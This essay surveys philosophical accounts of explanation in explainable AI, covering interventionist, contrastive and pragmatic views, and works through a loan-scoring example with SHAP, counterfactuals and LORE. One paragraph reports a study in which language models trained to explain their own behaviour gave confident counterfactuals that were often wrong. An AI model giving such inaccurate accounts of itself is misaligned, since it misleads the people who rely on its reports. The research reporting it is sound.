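The sign := means that the right-hand side sets the left-hand side and not the reverse. An intervention on a variable replaces whatever normally sets it with a fixed value. Setting the income to 40 gives a score of 20 and an approval. If a clerk instead overwrites the score with 25, the first equation no longer applies and the decision becomes "approve". The income is still 30, so the score doesn't explain the income. Some philosophers accept such interventions on a model but deny that they reveal causes.

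### A rule that covers a changed case

Buijsman (2022), in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, adapts Woodward's definition to a black box, meaning a model whose workings the user cannot follow. Write b for the black box, x₁ for the actual input, and ε for the largest error one is willing to accept. A generalisation G explains the output if

> G(x₁) = b(x₁) ± ε

and there is at least one other input x₂ for which

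> G(x₂) = b(x₂) ± ε and b(x₂) ≠ b(x₁)

For the loan applicant, the rule "at a debt of 10, the lender approves applicants with an income of at least 40 and refuses the rest" passes the test because it correctly gives a refusal at an income of 30 and an approval at 40. The rule "the lender refuses everyone who has an income of 30 and a debt of 10 and signs in blue ink" fails because it covers no approvals.

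However, the formula is too permissive. Suppose someone with an income of 60 and a debt of 10 applied in black ink and got the loan. The rule "approve black ink, refuse blue" matches both that approval and the refusal of our applicant, so it satisfies the formula. Woodward's definition excludes the rule, because an intervention on the ink would leave the income at 30 and the lender would still refuse. Buijsman presumably intends the same, so the formula should require that x₂ differ from x₁ only in the features that the rule mentions.

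The error margin causes another problem when the output is a number. With a margin of 1, the rule "every applicant scores 10.5" is within the margin of both this applicant's score of 10 and the score of 11 they would get with an income of 31. Those scores differ, so the rule would count as an explanation even though it uses none of the inputs. Requiring the two outputs to differ by more than twice the margin would prevent this.

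Even after these repairs, the standard is low. The crude surrogate "approve if income is at least 40", which ignores debt, still passes because it correctly predicts the output for our applicant and for the same applicant with an income of 40. Woodward calls his requirements minimal, and both he and Buijsman leave the question of why one rule is better than another to a theory of explanatory depth.

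These explanations identify causes of the model's output, not of anything in the world. Buijsman points out that if a program calculates a flagpole's height from its shadow, the shadow's length explains the program's answer, though not the flagpole's height. Similarly, an applicant can learn from the loan rule what would change the lender's decision, but not what would make a borrower more likely to repay. Buijsman's *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning* cites technical results showing that standard machine-learning models cannot support the kind of causal inference that models built for that purpose can.

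Models are much easier to intervene on than plants. Watson and Floridi, who also build on Woodward, give three reasons: nothing except the inputs affects a fitted model's output, the same input normally gives the same output, and any well-formed query returns an output quickly and with little effort. An analyst can therefore change the income, hold the debt fixed and read off the result. This is harder when the question is about something that isn't an input. If a model uses postcodes, which often indicate race, finding out how the output would have differed for a person of another race requires a second model of how race and postcode are related.

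### Which tools pass

Buijsman concludes that several popular tools do not produce explanations. The table applies his standard to the loan and includes LORE, a tool by Guidotti and colleagues that uses rules to explain single outputs.

| Tool | What it returns for the applicant | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counterfactual explanation | Approval at an income of 40 with the same debt | A rule |
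| Saliency map | Debt twice as bright as income | A rule and a changed case |
| SHAP | −20 for income and −4 for debt | A rule, and a choice of what to compare with |
| LORE | A rule for the refusal, and separate changed cases | A single rule that covers both |
| Decision tree | A branch that ends in refusal, beside others that end in approval | Usually nothing |

Buijsman argues against bare counterfactuals with the example of a window broken by a baseball. "If the ball had been slower, the window would not have broken" seems to explain something. "If the Earth had had a certain larger mass, the window would not have broken" may also be true, since strong enough gravity would bring the ball down before it reached the glass, but it explains very little to anyone who doesn't see that connection. Buijsman concludes that the first counterfactual helps only because it suggests the rule that glass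 breaks when hit above a certain speed.

Counterfactuals about small changes can be just as unhelpful as the one about the Earth's mass, so the remoteness of that change is not the only problem. One image classifier labelled a photograph of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel as a banana, but labelled it correctly when the shovel was red or blue. "With a red shovel, the label would have been correct" is a true counterfactual about a nearby image, but the viewer still has to guess what rule the classifier follows.

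People can also infer the wrong rule. A loan applicant who hears that an income of 40 would have been enough may conclude that 40 is always enough, take on another 2 of debt, and reapply with an income of 40. The score would be 40 − 24 = 16, and the lender would refuse again. In *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, Baron (2023) discusses a systematic review by Chou and colleagues that raises a related doubt about whether the counterfactual approach provides causal understanding.

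A rule is also a poor explanation if it doesn't show what would have changed the output. Fong and Vedaldi, who developed an improved kind of saliency map, define an explanation as a rule that predicts a black box's response to certain inputs. One of their examples is the rule that a robin classifier gives a positive output for all images of robins and no others. Buijsman compares this to answering a child who asks "why is that a robin?" with a long list of robin sightings. "Because it has a red breast" is a better answer, since it implies that a bird without one would be called something else.

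The saliency maps that people see seem to show which pixels matter but not how the output depends on them. This seems less true of the derivatives behind the maps. For the loan model, the slopes of 1 and −2, together with the score of 10, imply that one more unit of income would bring the score to 11, which gives both a rule and a changed case. Simonyan and colleagues discarded the signs of the derivatives when they drew their maps, so a viewer can't tell whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score. LIME fits a linear formula, which can meet this view's standard if it fits well and the user gets the whole formula, but not if the user gets only a ranking of features.

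Buijsman thinks that tools which fail this test can still be useful. Saliency maps showed that one classifier relied on human fingers to recognise the tench, a fish, because most of the training photographs of tench showed it in someone's hands. An engineer who sees the fingers highlighted knows that something is wrong, even without a full explanation.

LORE comes closer to giving one rule for both the actual case and a changed one, but Buijsman denies that it does so, using the example of a loan application. LORE returns a rule that denies the loan to a clerk under 26 with an income of 800 and no car. It adds separately that the model would grant the loan if the income were above 900 or if the applicant were an employer. Neither the rule nor these conditions cover the same clerk with an income of 850.

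This verdict is debatable, because one could join the two statements into a single rule that doesn't cover values between 800 and 900, and Buijsman's formula allows such gaps. Hitchcock and Woodward offer a reason to rule them out. A wildly oscillating formula will match the truth at scattered points, but they don't think it explains anything. They suggest that an explanatory generalisation should hold for all changes within some neighbourhood of the actual values. In the clerk's case, that neighbourhood would have to stretch from 800 to beyond 900, and LORE's output doesn't cover the values between 800 and 900.

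Decision trees have no such gap, since every input reaches a leaf. They pass as long as a leaf with a different output is also correct for at least one changed case. Sets of extracted rules can pass too, but covering both outputs may take several rules.

### Whether rules help people predict a model

Buijsman also appeals to experiments with users. If a counterfactual on its own explains only by suggesting a rule, then users who are given rules should understand a system better than users who are given cases.

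In a controlled study, Lim, Dey and Avrahami showed over 200 participants examples of a system's operation with automatically generated explanations, then tested their understanding. Explanations of why the system behaved as it did improved understanding and increased trust. Explanations of why it did *not* behave in some other way led to lower understanding, though performance was still adequate. Buijsman cites this study and a later one by Lim and Dey as evidence that decision rules lead to the most accurate predictions. The "why not" result fits his account less well, because he holds that a full explanation includes a contrast with some other output.

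In 2021, van der Waa and colleagues compared rules with examples as explanations of a system's advice about insulin. According to Buijsman, participants who saw two counterfactual cases for each decision were no better than participants who saw no explanation at identifying the decisive factor or predicting what the system would do. Participants who saw a rule were significantly better at identifying the factor, but no better at predicting what the system would do.

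This is only half of what Buijsman needs, because a generalisation is supposed to help people with new cases. Van der Waa and colleagues suspect that their rules were too narrow, since each applied to a single decision. One rule was, in effect, that with at most one unit of alcohol the system would have advised a normal dose. That is close to a counterfactual, differing mainly in that it covers a range of values, so the comparison shows little about rules in general.

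Chromik and colleagues, also in 2021, found that users who see Shapley explanations of several single outputs generalise from them, usually incorrectly. In 2020, Alqaraawi and colleagues found that users struggle to generalise from saliency maps. Both results are reasons to state the rule instead of leaving people to guess it, though neither shows that people do better when they are given the rule.

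Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025), in *From Facts to Foils*, asked 17 people to compare counterfactual and causal explanations of a rule-based smart environment. Participants preferred causal explanations for their simpler language and when time was short, but preferred counterfactual ones when they wanted to fix a problem. The study was small and measured people's preferences, which may not match what helps them understand.

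Other researchers test the explanations that language models give of their own behaviour. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the term "counterfactual simulation" for a test in which a predictor sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, and then predicts the output for a changed input. This tests directly whether an explanation answers Woodward's what-if questions. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), Hong and Roth found that models' step-by-step rationales help with these predictions substantially more than feature attributions put into words. That fits Buijsman's low opinion of attributions. But the predictor is often another language model, which can bypass the explanation, according to the paper's subtitle.

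*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports less encouraging results from training two language models to explain their own odd behaviour and mistakes. Five other models predicted how each would respond to changed prompts. Before the training, the explanations didn't improve the predictions. Afterwards, they helped the weaker predictors but hurt the stronger ones, because the trained models gave confident, specific counterfactuals that were often wrong. Interventionists require such counterfactuals to be true, so these explanations often failed despite having the right form.

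### Deeper and shallower explanations

A crude rule and an exact one can both pass, so the account needs a way to rank them. Hitchcock and Woodward consider an explanation deeper if its generalisation holds under a wider range of changes. Galileo's law relates the height of a fall to the time it takes, but the version for Earth fails on Mars. Newton's laws are deeper because they include the planet's mass and radius as variables. The rule "At a debt of 10, the lender approves from an income of 40" is like Galileo's law because it fails when the debt changes. "Approve if income minus twice the debt is at least 20" is deeper because it still holds when either income or debt changes.

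A deeper explanation can be less accurate. A theory of plant physiology would be deeper than the formula for water and fertiliser, but it might predict this plant's height less accurately. Buijsman likewise allows that a small decision tree may explain more than a larger, somewhat more accurate one.

He also prefers generalisations that apply to more than one model. One explanation of the tench classifier is that its training data strongly linked an irrelevant feature to the label, so using that feature was the easiest way to become more accurate. The same explanation covers a recruitment system that rejects women who apply for engineering jobs. His preference seems to conflict with Hitchcock and Woodward's view that the right sort of generality concerns how the system in question would behave if its own properties changed, not whether the explanation covers other systems. But an engineer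 can also infer from the explanation that this classifier would probably have ignored fingers if its training photographs had included tench without them. Hitchcock and Woodward want that sort of generality, and it seems a better reason to value the explanation than its fit with a recruitment system.

The choice of variables matters too. One could answer every what-if question about a black box with a list of its outputs for all possible inputs, but the list would be a poor explanation. Buijsman thinks this is partly because its variables are not abstract enough. He borrows Woodward's example of a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red and now pecks at a scarlet patch. "Because the patch was red" is a better explanation than "because it was scarlet", since the pigeon would have pecked at other reds as well. Similarly, "the image is mostly yellow" probably explains the banana label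 better than a list of yellow pixels.

The philosopher Laura Franklin-Hall objects that this reasoning favors explanations that are too abstract. Suppose the pigeon also pecks when someone offers it food, tickles its chin or sends an electrical signal into its cerebellum, and we call all of these things, along with red patches, "stimulating". "The pigeon pecked because something stimulating happened" uses a more abstract variable and covers every case in which the pigeon pecks, but it is a worse explanation than the one about red.

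Buijsman answers with Thomas Blanchard's condition that we should prefer the more specific variable first and the more abstract one only after that. Red is more specific than "stimulating" because adding or removing food makes no difference to the peck as long as the patch stays red. Scarlet is not more specific than red in this sense, because nobody can turn the patch crimson while keeping it scarlet.

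But this reply works only if there is a single patch. With several patches, we can add or remove a crimson patch while a scarlet one stays, and the pigeon pecks either way. "A scarlet patch was present" is then more specific than "a red patch was present", so Blanchard's condition favours the wrong explanation. Photographs usually contain many things, so the same difficulty could easily arise for image classifiers.

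Michael Strevens's account of explanation offers another solution. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, his account holds that an explanation should omit every detail the outcome did not depend on, such as exactly how a window shattered, but should not group together causes that are physically very different, such as a rock and a sonic boom. This would exclude "stimulating" and keep "red". For a black box, however, someone would have to decide which inputs are similar enough to group together, and physics is unlikely to help.

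### The explanation game

Even the complete formula of a deep network meets Woodward's requirements. Watson and Floridi imagine that Alice asks why a network labelled a photograph "cat", and Bob answers by writing out all hundred layers, with a million parameters each. The formula is true, gives "cat" for this photograph, and correctly gives "dog" if a dog replaces the cat. But Alice still can't predict what the network would do with another picture without running it.

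Watson and Floridi therefore add simplicity and relevance to accuracy, in what they call an explanation game:

1. Alice says which output she wants to understand, which other output she has in mind, and what terms the explanation should use. For handwritten digits, she might want curves and edges instead of pixels. She also brings her beliefs, the choices she faces and what each outcome is worth to her.
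2. Bob translates the inputs into those terms and fits a simpler model, such as a short list of rules, to the black box, usually near Alice's case.
3. Alice asks Bob's model what-if questions until she thinks she can answer them herself.

The explanation is more accurate when Bob's model matches the black box more closely, and simpler when Alice's own answers match Bob's model more closely. Simplicity therefore depends on the person, and a rule that is simple for an engineer may not be simple for an applicant. The explanation's relevance is the expected value to Alice of the best action available to her after hearing it.

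Usually no explanation is best on all three scores, so the players look for explanations that they could not improve on one score without losing on another. Watson and Floridi argue that the players will almost surely find them if the models they use have limited flexibility, every what-if question has a unique answer that they can work out, and Alice revises her beliefs rationally. Translating the inputs may still take too long, since there are over a billion ways just to choose which of 30 features to keep.

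They defend relevance with the example of a bad bank that lends only to people who are white or wealthy, where the law protects race but not wealth. The bank refuses Alice, who is poor and Black. It could explain the refusal with "because you are not wealthy" or "because you are not white". These explanations are equally simple, and each, treated as a one-factor rule, matches the bank's decisions for three of the four combinations of race and wealth. But Alice learns that she may have grounds to sue only from the second. The full rule, "white or wealthy", would be a better explanation than either, but a bank that can choose what to disclose has little reason to offer it.

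Suppose suing is worth 10 to Alice if race was the cause and −5 if wealth was, while not suing is worth 0. If the first explanation leaves her thinking that race is only 10% likely, suing has an expected value of 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5, so her best option is not to sue, which is worth 0. If the second explanation raises the probability to 90%, suing has an expected value of 8.5. The second explanation is therefore more relevant by Watson and Floridi's measure.

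However, an explanation also scores higher on this measure if it brings good news. Suppose a different bank did ignore race, and Alice starts out thinking the two causes equally likely. Suing seems worth 2.5 to her, so she would sue. If an explanation convinces her that wealth was the cause, she avoids a hopeless lawsuit, but the value of her best option falls from 2.5 to 0. It would be better to measure how much an explanation improves her choice.

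### Whether a what-if answer tells anyone why

In *Causal-Manipulationist Approaches to Explaining Machine Learning*, a chapter of Illari and Russo's *Routledge Handbook of Causality and Causal Methods*, Durán (2025) argues that both Buijsman's version and the explanation game fall short when someone asks *why* an algorithm generates an output. Both are meant to answer *how* it does so. The chapter examines what answering *why* would require, including how to identify the relations of dependence that explain and whether there is an alternative to requiring that an explanation be true.

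The loan case lends this objection some support. An applicant who knows the lender's formula can work out every decision the lender would make and still wonder why debt counts double. The ideal gas law raised a similar worry about Woodward's account, because people could use the law to calculate how a gas would behave while misunderstanding what was happening inside it.

An interventionist can reply that the applicant is now asking for an explanation of the weight of −2 instead of the output. That weight depends on the lender's records. If past borrowers with large debts had repaid more often, training would probably have given debt a smaller weight, and the lender could test this by retraining the model on altered records. So the account can explain the formula as well as the output. But the applicant may be asking what justifies counting debt double, and describing what would have changed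 the weight does not answer that.

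## The view that the answer depends on who asks and what they compare

Two people can ask why the lender refused the same loan and need different answers. The applicant may be comparing the refusal with a neighbour's approval last week, while a regulator may be comparing the lender with other lenders, who count debt only once. Some philosophers hold that a why-question is incomplete until someone supplies the comparison, and that explaining means answering the completed question.

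### What a why-question contains

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, argues that an explanation is an answer and not, as Hempel thought, an argument. On this account a why-question has three parts:

- The topic, P, is the fact to explain, such as that the lender refused this applicant.
- The contrast class, X, contains the topic and the alternatives the asker has in mind.
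- The relevance relation, R, settles what sort of reason the asker wants.

An answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". Anyone who gives it claims that P is true, that the other members of X are false, that A is true, and that A is relevant in the sense of R.

In van Fraassen's example, an engineer at a power station asks why a conductor is warped. The engineer may want to know why this conductor warped and not another one, or why it warped instead of keeping its shape. The relevance relation, which determines what kind of factor counts as an answer, can vary too. The engineer may want the events that led up to the warping, the standing conditions that made it possible, or the function that a warped conductor serves. "Why does the blood circulate?" also has one good answer about the heart's pumping and another about the body's need for oxygen.

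This structure also shows when to reject a question. If the applicant asks why the lender refused them and not their neighbour, but the lender refused the neighbour too, the lender should correct the question instead of answering it.

Van Fraassen uses a story to challenge the usual verdict on the flagpole. A guest asks why a tower casts such a long shadow over the terrace. The host replies that the tower is tall, and that he built it to honour Marie Antoinette, with one foot for each year since her birth. That night a maid tells the guest that the host built the tower where he had murdered a woman he loved, and made it tall enough for its shadow to cover, at every sunset, the terrace where he had first declared his love. If the maid is right, the length of the shadow explains the height of the tower, at least for someone who wants to know the tower's purpose. An interventionist can reply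 that the host's wish for a long shadow explains the height, and that this wish came before the tower. But purposes matter for models too. If the lender chose the threshold of 20 to refuse half of all applicants, the intended refusals help explain the threshold.

Van Fraassen is less confident about how to tell good answers from bad ones, but proposes asking how probable the answer is, how strongly it favours the topic over the alternatives, and whether some other answer makes it irrelevant. Suppose a university rejects Janet, and it admits a smaller share of women than of men. Each department admits men and women at about the same rate, but women apply more often to departments that reject most people. "Because she is a woman" seems to favour the rejection, but once we know that Janet applied to the history department, her sex makes no further difference to the probability that she is rejected.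 Her choice of department is therefore the better answer.

The second criterion helps with the language model that wrote "canal" after "The old bridge crosses the". The preceding text explains why the model wrote "canal" rather than "bicycle", because it strongly favours "canal". Explaining why the model wrote "canal" rather than "river" still requires citing the seed, since the text does not favour "canal" over "river".

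### A difference between two cases

Lipton's *Making a Difference* proposes that an answer to a contrastive question, why E happened rather than F, should cite a cause of E that has no counterpart in the case of F. During a famine in India, a peasant may blame the drought while a World Health Organization official blames the government for not storing enough food. Both can be right, because the drought explains why India has a famine this year and not in other years, while the lack of reserves explains why the famine is in India and not in other countries that also had a drought.

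The philosopher David Lewis had suggested a different condition: to explain why E happened rather than F, one cites a cause of E that would not have caused F if F had happened. On this condition, Monash University's invitation explains why Lewis went there in 1979 rather than to Oxford. Lipton objects that the invitation would meet Lewis's condition even if Oxford had also invited him, in which case it would not explain the choice. On Lipton's own condition, the invitation explains the choice only if Oxford did not invite him.

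In the loan case, the answer depends on which neighbour we compare the applicant with. Our applicant has an income of 30, a debt of 10 and a score of 10.

- A neighbour with an income of 45 and a debt of 10 scores 25 and gets the loan. The difference is income.
- A neighbour with an income of 30 and a debt of 4 scores 22 and gets the loan. The difference is debt.
- A neighbour with an income of 60 and a debt of 15 scores 30 and gets the loan in spite of the larger debt. Income made the difference again.
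- A neighbour with an income of 50 and a debt of 5 scores 40. Both features differ, and either difference alone would have been enough to get our applicant the loan.

Lipton admits that the condition needs more work for cases with several differences, like the last one, and for cases where the differences have opposing effects.

Lipton also suggests why people ask contrastive questions. Someone who asks why the lender refused the loan wants to know, roughly, what would have been different beforehand if the lender had approved it. That has no definite answer, because the income might have been higher, the debt lower or the formula more lenient. Naming a neighbour removes much of the vagueness, because it holds fixed whatever the two cases share. If the neighbour also has a debt of 10, the answer has to be about income. The asker doesn't need to know in advance what the two cases have in common.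 Counterfactual tools also have many possible answers to choose from, and they usually narrow them with a programmer's choice of distance measure rather than the applicant's choice of neighbour.

Contrasts also help with repairs. Suppose a car is belching black smoke and its owner has a complete deductive explanation of the smoke. Many of the causes it lists also keep the engine running, so removing one might just stop the car. An explanation of why the car is smoking rather than running normally is much more useful.

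Some philosophers doubt that contrasts add anything. Temple (1988) argues in *The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions* that "Why P?" and "Why P rather than Q?" can and should have equivalent readings. This is plausible when the lender can only approve or refuse an applicant, since whatever explains the refusal also explains why it was not an approval. It is less plausible when the contrast is with another person, since a full explanation of our applicant's refusal need not mention the neighbour. It also fails when there are many possible outputs. The yellow shovel may explain why a classifier labelled a photograph "banana" rather than "dragonfly", but probably not why it labelled it "banana" rather than "lemon".

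### How contrast reached explainable AI

These ideas became well known in XAI largely through Miller's (2017) *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of what philosophers, psychologists and other social scientists have found about how people explain things to one another. Yao's (2021) *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* sums up the main lessons: people prefer causes in contrastive terms, cite a few causes instead of all of them, find statistical generalisations alone unsatisfying, and explain to pass on knowledge.

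Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, call contrast perhaps the most important of these findings. Most researchers they draw on think that every why-question has a contrast, even if the asker leaves it unspoken. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg see this as good news for programmers, because one can fully explain the difference between two cases without knowing everything that caused either. They also warn against AI researchers designing explanations without consulting people who study explanation.

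The second lesson is that people select among causes. The causes of our applicant's refusal include the lender's old records, the training routine, the threshold and the clerk who typed in the numbers, and nobody wants to hear about all of them. *XAI-P-T* (2020), a short review, describes Miller's picture as a process in which people generate possible causes, select some and evaluate the resulting explanation. The social side is a conversation, so a good answer depends on what the other person already knows. An applicant who knows the lender's formula and still asks about the refusal may want to check which income and debt the lender has on file. Watson and Floridi's explanation game, in which Alice keeps asking what-if questions, is one attempt to formalize such a conversation.

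Yao points out that these lessons mostly concern how to present an explanation so that it improves someone's understanding. Accuracy is a separate test, and an explanation can pass either test and fail the other. A lender could give the applicant a short, contrastive and friendly explanation that was false.

In practice, as Miller acknowledges, it can be hard to find out which contrast a person has in mind. Most software uses a default comparison instead, and the person reading the explanation may not know that there is one.

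### One applicant and three baselines

SHAP shows how much the default matters. For our linear model, each feature's score is its weight times the applicant's distance from the average in some reference group, which earlier had an average income of 50 and an average debt of 8. Suppose instead that all applicants have an average income of 40 and an average debt of 10. Our applicant's scores are then

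> income: 1 × (30 − 40) = −10
>
> debt: −2 × (10 − 10) = 0

Now suppose that the lender approves half of all applicants, and that the approved half have an average income of 50 and an average debt of 5. The refused half must then average 30 and 15. The lender could use any of these groups as the baseline:

| Reference group | Average income | Average debt | Average score | SHAP score for income | SHAP score for debt |
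| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All applicants | 40 | 10 | 20 | −10 | 0 |
| Approved applicants | 50 | 5 | 40 | −20 | −10 |
| Refused applicants | 30 | 15 | 0 | 0 | +10 |

In every row, the average score and the two SHAP scores add up to 10, which is what the model gave this applicant. The model, the applicant and the output are the same throughout, and only the contrast differs. Debt has no effect in the first row, counts against the applicant in the second and counts in the applicant's favour in the third. (Among approved applicants, income and debt will usually be correlated, because people with more debt need more income to get a loan. These figures are for the version of SHAP that ignores such correlations.)

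Debt gets a zero in the first row because this applicant owes exactly as much as the average applicant. In Lipton's terms, debt cannot explain a difference between two cases that have the same debt. Debt still mattered to the refusal, because if the applicant cut it to 5, the score would be 30 − 10 = 20 and the lender would approve the loan.

The second row is useful to an applicant who wants to know what successful applicants have that they lack, and the first to an engineer who wants to know why this score is lower than usual. The software can mislead people if it reports "debt: 0" without naming the reference group. A lender that wanted to avoid discussing why it counts debt double could choose the first baseline, and every number it gave this applicant would still be correct.

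### Different jobs and different questions

People can differ in what they need to know as well as in what they compare. Zednik's *Solving the Black Box Problem* starts from the idea that a system is opaque only relative to a particular person, who lacks the knowledge needed to explain it. A loan system is opaque to a bank clerk who does not know which format to use for a date of birth, and to a loan officer who does not know that an output of 0.794 means a high risk. A regulator may not know whether the system associates foreign birth with risk, and an engineer may not know which part of the program to change if it does.

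To sort these needs, Zednik borrows a scheme that the neuroscientist David Marr published in 1982 for studying systems that process information, such as the visual system. It has three levels. The computational level concerns what a system does and why, the algorithmic level how it does it, and the implementational level where in the hardware this happens. Applied to our lender, the scheme looks like this:

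| Question | Level | Who is most likely to ask | An answer in the loan case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What does the system do? | Computational | Operators, such as clerks who enter the data | For an income of 30 and a debt of 10, it returns a score of 10 |
| Why does it do that? | Computational | Loan officers, regulators, applicants, and past borrowers whose data the lender used | In the lender's records, people with large debts repaid less often |
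| How does it do it? | Algorithmic | Developers | It subtracts the debt from the income twice |
| Where does it do it? | Implementational | Mostly hardware engineers | On a particular server in a particular country |

As Zednik recognises, a person's role only loosely determines which questions they ask. Applicants, for example, may care where a system runs, because countries have different rules about storing personal data. A single tool can also serve people in different roles. A map of the inputs that mattered most can help a clerk find a mistyped date or help a regulator see whether place of birth affected the result.

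Zednik uses "why" in an unusual sense, to ask which regularity in the world a system is tracking. He illustrates this with a well-known and probably apocryphal story about a network trained to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. In the training photographs, all the friendly tanks stood in sunshine and all the enemy tanks under cloud, so the network learned to sort the photographs correctly by recognising the weather.

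That is a good question for a regulator to ask, but the applicant may be asking about one output and not about borrowers in general. If large debts only seemed to go with defaults because the lender's records contained so many errors, the formula would track no regularity in the world, but it would still explain the refusal.

Yao also adapts Marr's levels, and adds a social level above them. A model only returns a score. People decided to use it, and they decide what to do with its outputs. Our lender refuses everyone who scores below 20. With a threshold of 10, the same score from the same model would have led to an approval. An applicant who hears only about income and debt will not learn that someone chose the threshold.

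### The argument that the tools answer one question

All this suggests that different people need different tools. A group of researchers based mostly in Karlsruhe reached a more deflating conclusion. Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024), in *What do algorithms explain?*, imagine that Alice's spam filter has classified one of her emails as spam. They list seven questions she might ask:

1. Why did the filter classify this email as spam?
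2. How does the filter distinguish spam from other email?
3. What distinguishes spam from other email in the training data?
4. How does the filter work?
5. Does it work like the filter she used before?
6. Why does it disagree with her about this email?
7. What distinguishes spam from normal email in general?

They then rule out every question but the second. The seventh is about the world, whereas XAI algorithms explain models. In their view, the first and fourth require explaining how someone collected the data and trained the filter, which tools like LIME ignore. The fifth and sixth have trivial answers, since two complex models almost never compute the same function and nobody should expect a complex model to agree with Alice. One way to answer the third is to simplify a trained complex filter, which amounts to answering the second.

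The remaining question, in its general form, is how to represent a model as a simple function of attributes that people can interpret. Renftle and colleagues divide it into two tasks, approximation and translation. Approximation means finding a simpler function that behaves like the model. Translation means replacing technical attributes, such as the value of a pixel, with ones that people have words for. Translation is trivial if an email filter's only input is a bit that records whether an email contains the word "money", but it may be impossible if the filter relies on a combination of numbers that no existing word describes. Renftle and colleagues find that researchers have produced many methods for approximation but fewer for translation.

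This usefully corrects the idea that XAI tools automatically produce trust or fairness, but the elimination is too quick in places. Most people who ask why a filter flagged an email want to know what it was about that email, not how the filter was trained, and a tool can help with that without any knowledge of the training. The sixth question is contrastive, and Alice can't learn which words the filter weighted differently than she did from the fact that models often disagree with people. Renftle and colleagues also have to count a single counterfactual as a local approximation of the model, although "with an income of 40 you would have got the loan" describes only one other case, not a function.

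They note that the internet address of an email's sender means something to a system administrator and little to most other people. Whether a function uses "interpreted" attributes therefore also depends on who is reading it.

For our lender, the formula "income minus twice the debt" fully answers the general question. Anyone who has it can work out the differences between the applicant and each neighbour and, given the averages, all three rows of SHAP scores. Räz likewise argues that people who can grasp an explanation of a whole model no longer need separate counterfactuals, because those follow from it. People usually can't grasp such an explanation of a deep network, so they have to settle for an approximation or a few selected comparisons.

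### How much the asker can decide

Räz accepts that contrasts are useful but denies that every explanation has one. An applicant can ask simply why they got this output, and if the model is simple enough, the lender can answer in full by describing the model. An applicant can also ask which inputs the lender used. That question has no contrast and is not a why-question, but the answer gives part of the explanation. It may be all the applicant needs, for instance if the lender recorded a debt of 5 as 10.

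His more important worry is that a contrast excludes other questions. Counterfactual explanations compare the applicant with other possible applicants and take the model for granted. But one can also ask why the lender used this model and not another. A formula that subtracted debt only once would give our applicant 30 − 10 = 20, and the lender would approve the loan. One can also ask what a model trained on other records would have done, or why a model is making such decisions at all. An applicant who hears only how to change their income is not led to ask these questions. Räz therefore thinks an open question is sometimes better than a focused one.

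Räz distinguishes between mild and radical dependence on context. With the mild kind, context determines only which question is being asked, and the answer then depends on the facts, so explanation doesn't become a matter of taste even if the asker chooses the contrast. If an applicant asks for the nearest input that would have led to approval, the answer has to describe where the model switches from refusing to approving, whatever the applicant would like to hear. SHAP values similarly stop depending on context once someone states the baseline. The claim that income contributes −10 relative to the average applicant is true no matter who reads it.

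In the radical version of this view, the context also settles what counts as an acceptable answer, so an explanation might depend on the asker's mood. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon raised a version of this objection to van Fraassen, who places no limits on the relevance relation. Suppose an applicant asks why the lender refused the loan and someone replies, "Because you received a letter of refusal." The reply is true, and since the lender sends such letters only to people it has refused, it favours refusal over approval as strongly as any answer could. But the letter came after the decision and doesn't explain it. Van Fraassen can say that people who ask about refusals want a different sort of reason, but his account doesn't rule out a relevance relation that would make the letter an acceptable answer. *What Are the Pragmatics of Explanation? (2020)* criticises the broader view that the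 truth of an explanatory sentence depends on a relevance relation and a contrast that the context selects.

The computer scientists Naik and Turán (2020) see the missing limits as an opportunity. In *Explanation from Specification*, they propose that users should specify the relevance relation and programmers should build a tool to fit it. A chemist who wants to know why a network classified a molecule as it did might ask for the part of the molecule that mattered most, while a lawyer might ask for arguments for and against a conclusion. Naik and Turán suggest this method for forensic, medical and scientific work, where experts already have some idea of what an explanation should look like. It would probably suit most loan applicants less well, because they don't have such an idea.

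Van Fraassen's wider philosophy of science suggests a limit on what users can decide. In *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology*, a chapter of the 1980 book *The Scientific Image*, he argues that people's interests can be a reason to use a theory but not a reason to think it true. Müller, Toborek and colleagues apply this idea to black-box models in *Constructive Empiricism for Explainable AI*. Their algorithm describes a model with rules such as "the lender refuses applicants with an income between 20 and 29 and a debt between 5 and 15". The rules must fit every output observed so far, and the algorithm revises them when a new output conflicts. Users can ask for shorter rules, as long as those rules still fit what the model did.

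Räz sees a further difficulty in explaining things to non-experts. A simplified explanation can mislead them if nobody says what it leaves out, but saying so may overwhelm them with the detail that the simplification was supposed to spare them. An expert could guide each person through what was left out, but this would take considerable resources. For Räz, an explanation has to be graspable as well as grounded in fact, so the entire history of an output is not an explanation of it, because nobody could take it in. In science, he holds, a community of trained people judges what is graspable, rather than each individual, and the community can be wrong.

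Erasmus and colleagues would disagree about the entire history. Because understanding varies from person to person, they leave the asker out of their definition of explanation and hold that the audience matters only for interpretation. If explanation depended on the asker, the same derivation would explain a mammogram's classification to an engineer but not to the patient. Will Fleisher, whom Renftle and colleagues quote, instead calls a model explainable *to* someone if a tool's explanation puts that person in a position to understand the model's decision.

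It makes sense to keep the listener's abilities out of the definition, since otherwise a lender could say that its formula explains nothing merely because an applicant is bad at arithmetic. The comparison the listener has in mind is harder to leave out, because it changes what there is to explain. A derivation of our applicant's refusal doesn't explain why the neighbour was approved. Even if the lender adds a derivation of that approval, the applicant still has to compare the two to find out that the difference was income.

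## The view that explaining an output means finding the mechanism inside the model

An applicant who has the lender's formula can work out why a neighbour got the loan, but still doesn't know how the lender's program computes a score. The program might double the debt before subtracting it, or subtract the debt twice, with the same result. Philosophers called the new mechanists hold that explaining a phenomenon means describing what produces it. For them, these two procedures are different explanations of the score, and at most one is true of the lender's program.

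Erasmus and colleagues argued that neural networks already satisfy the mechanistic account, among others. Mechanists who write about AI think most of the work of finding the mechanisms remains to be done.

### Parts, activities and organisation

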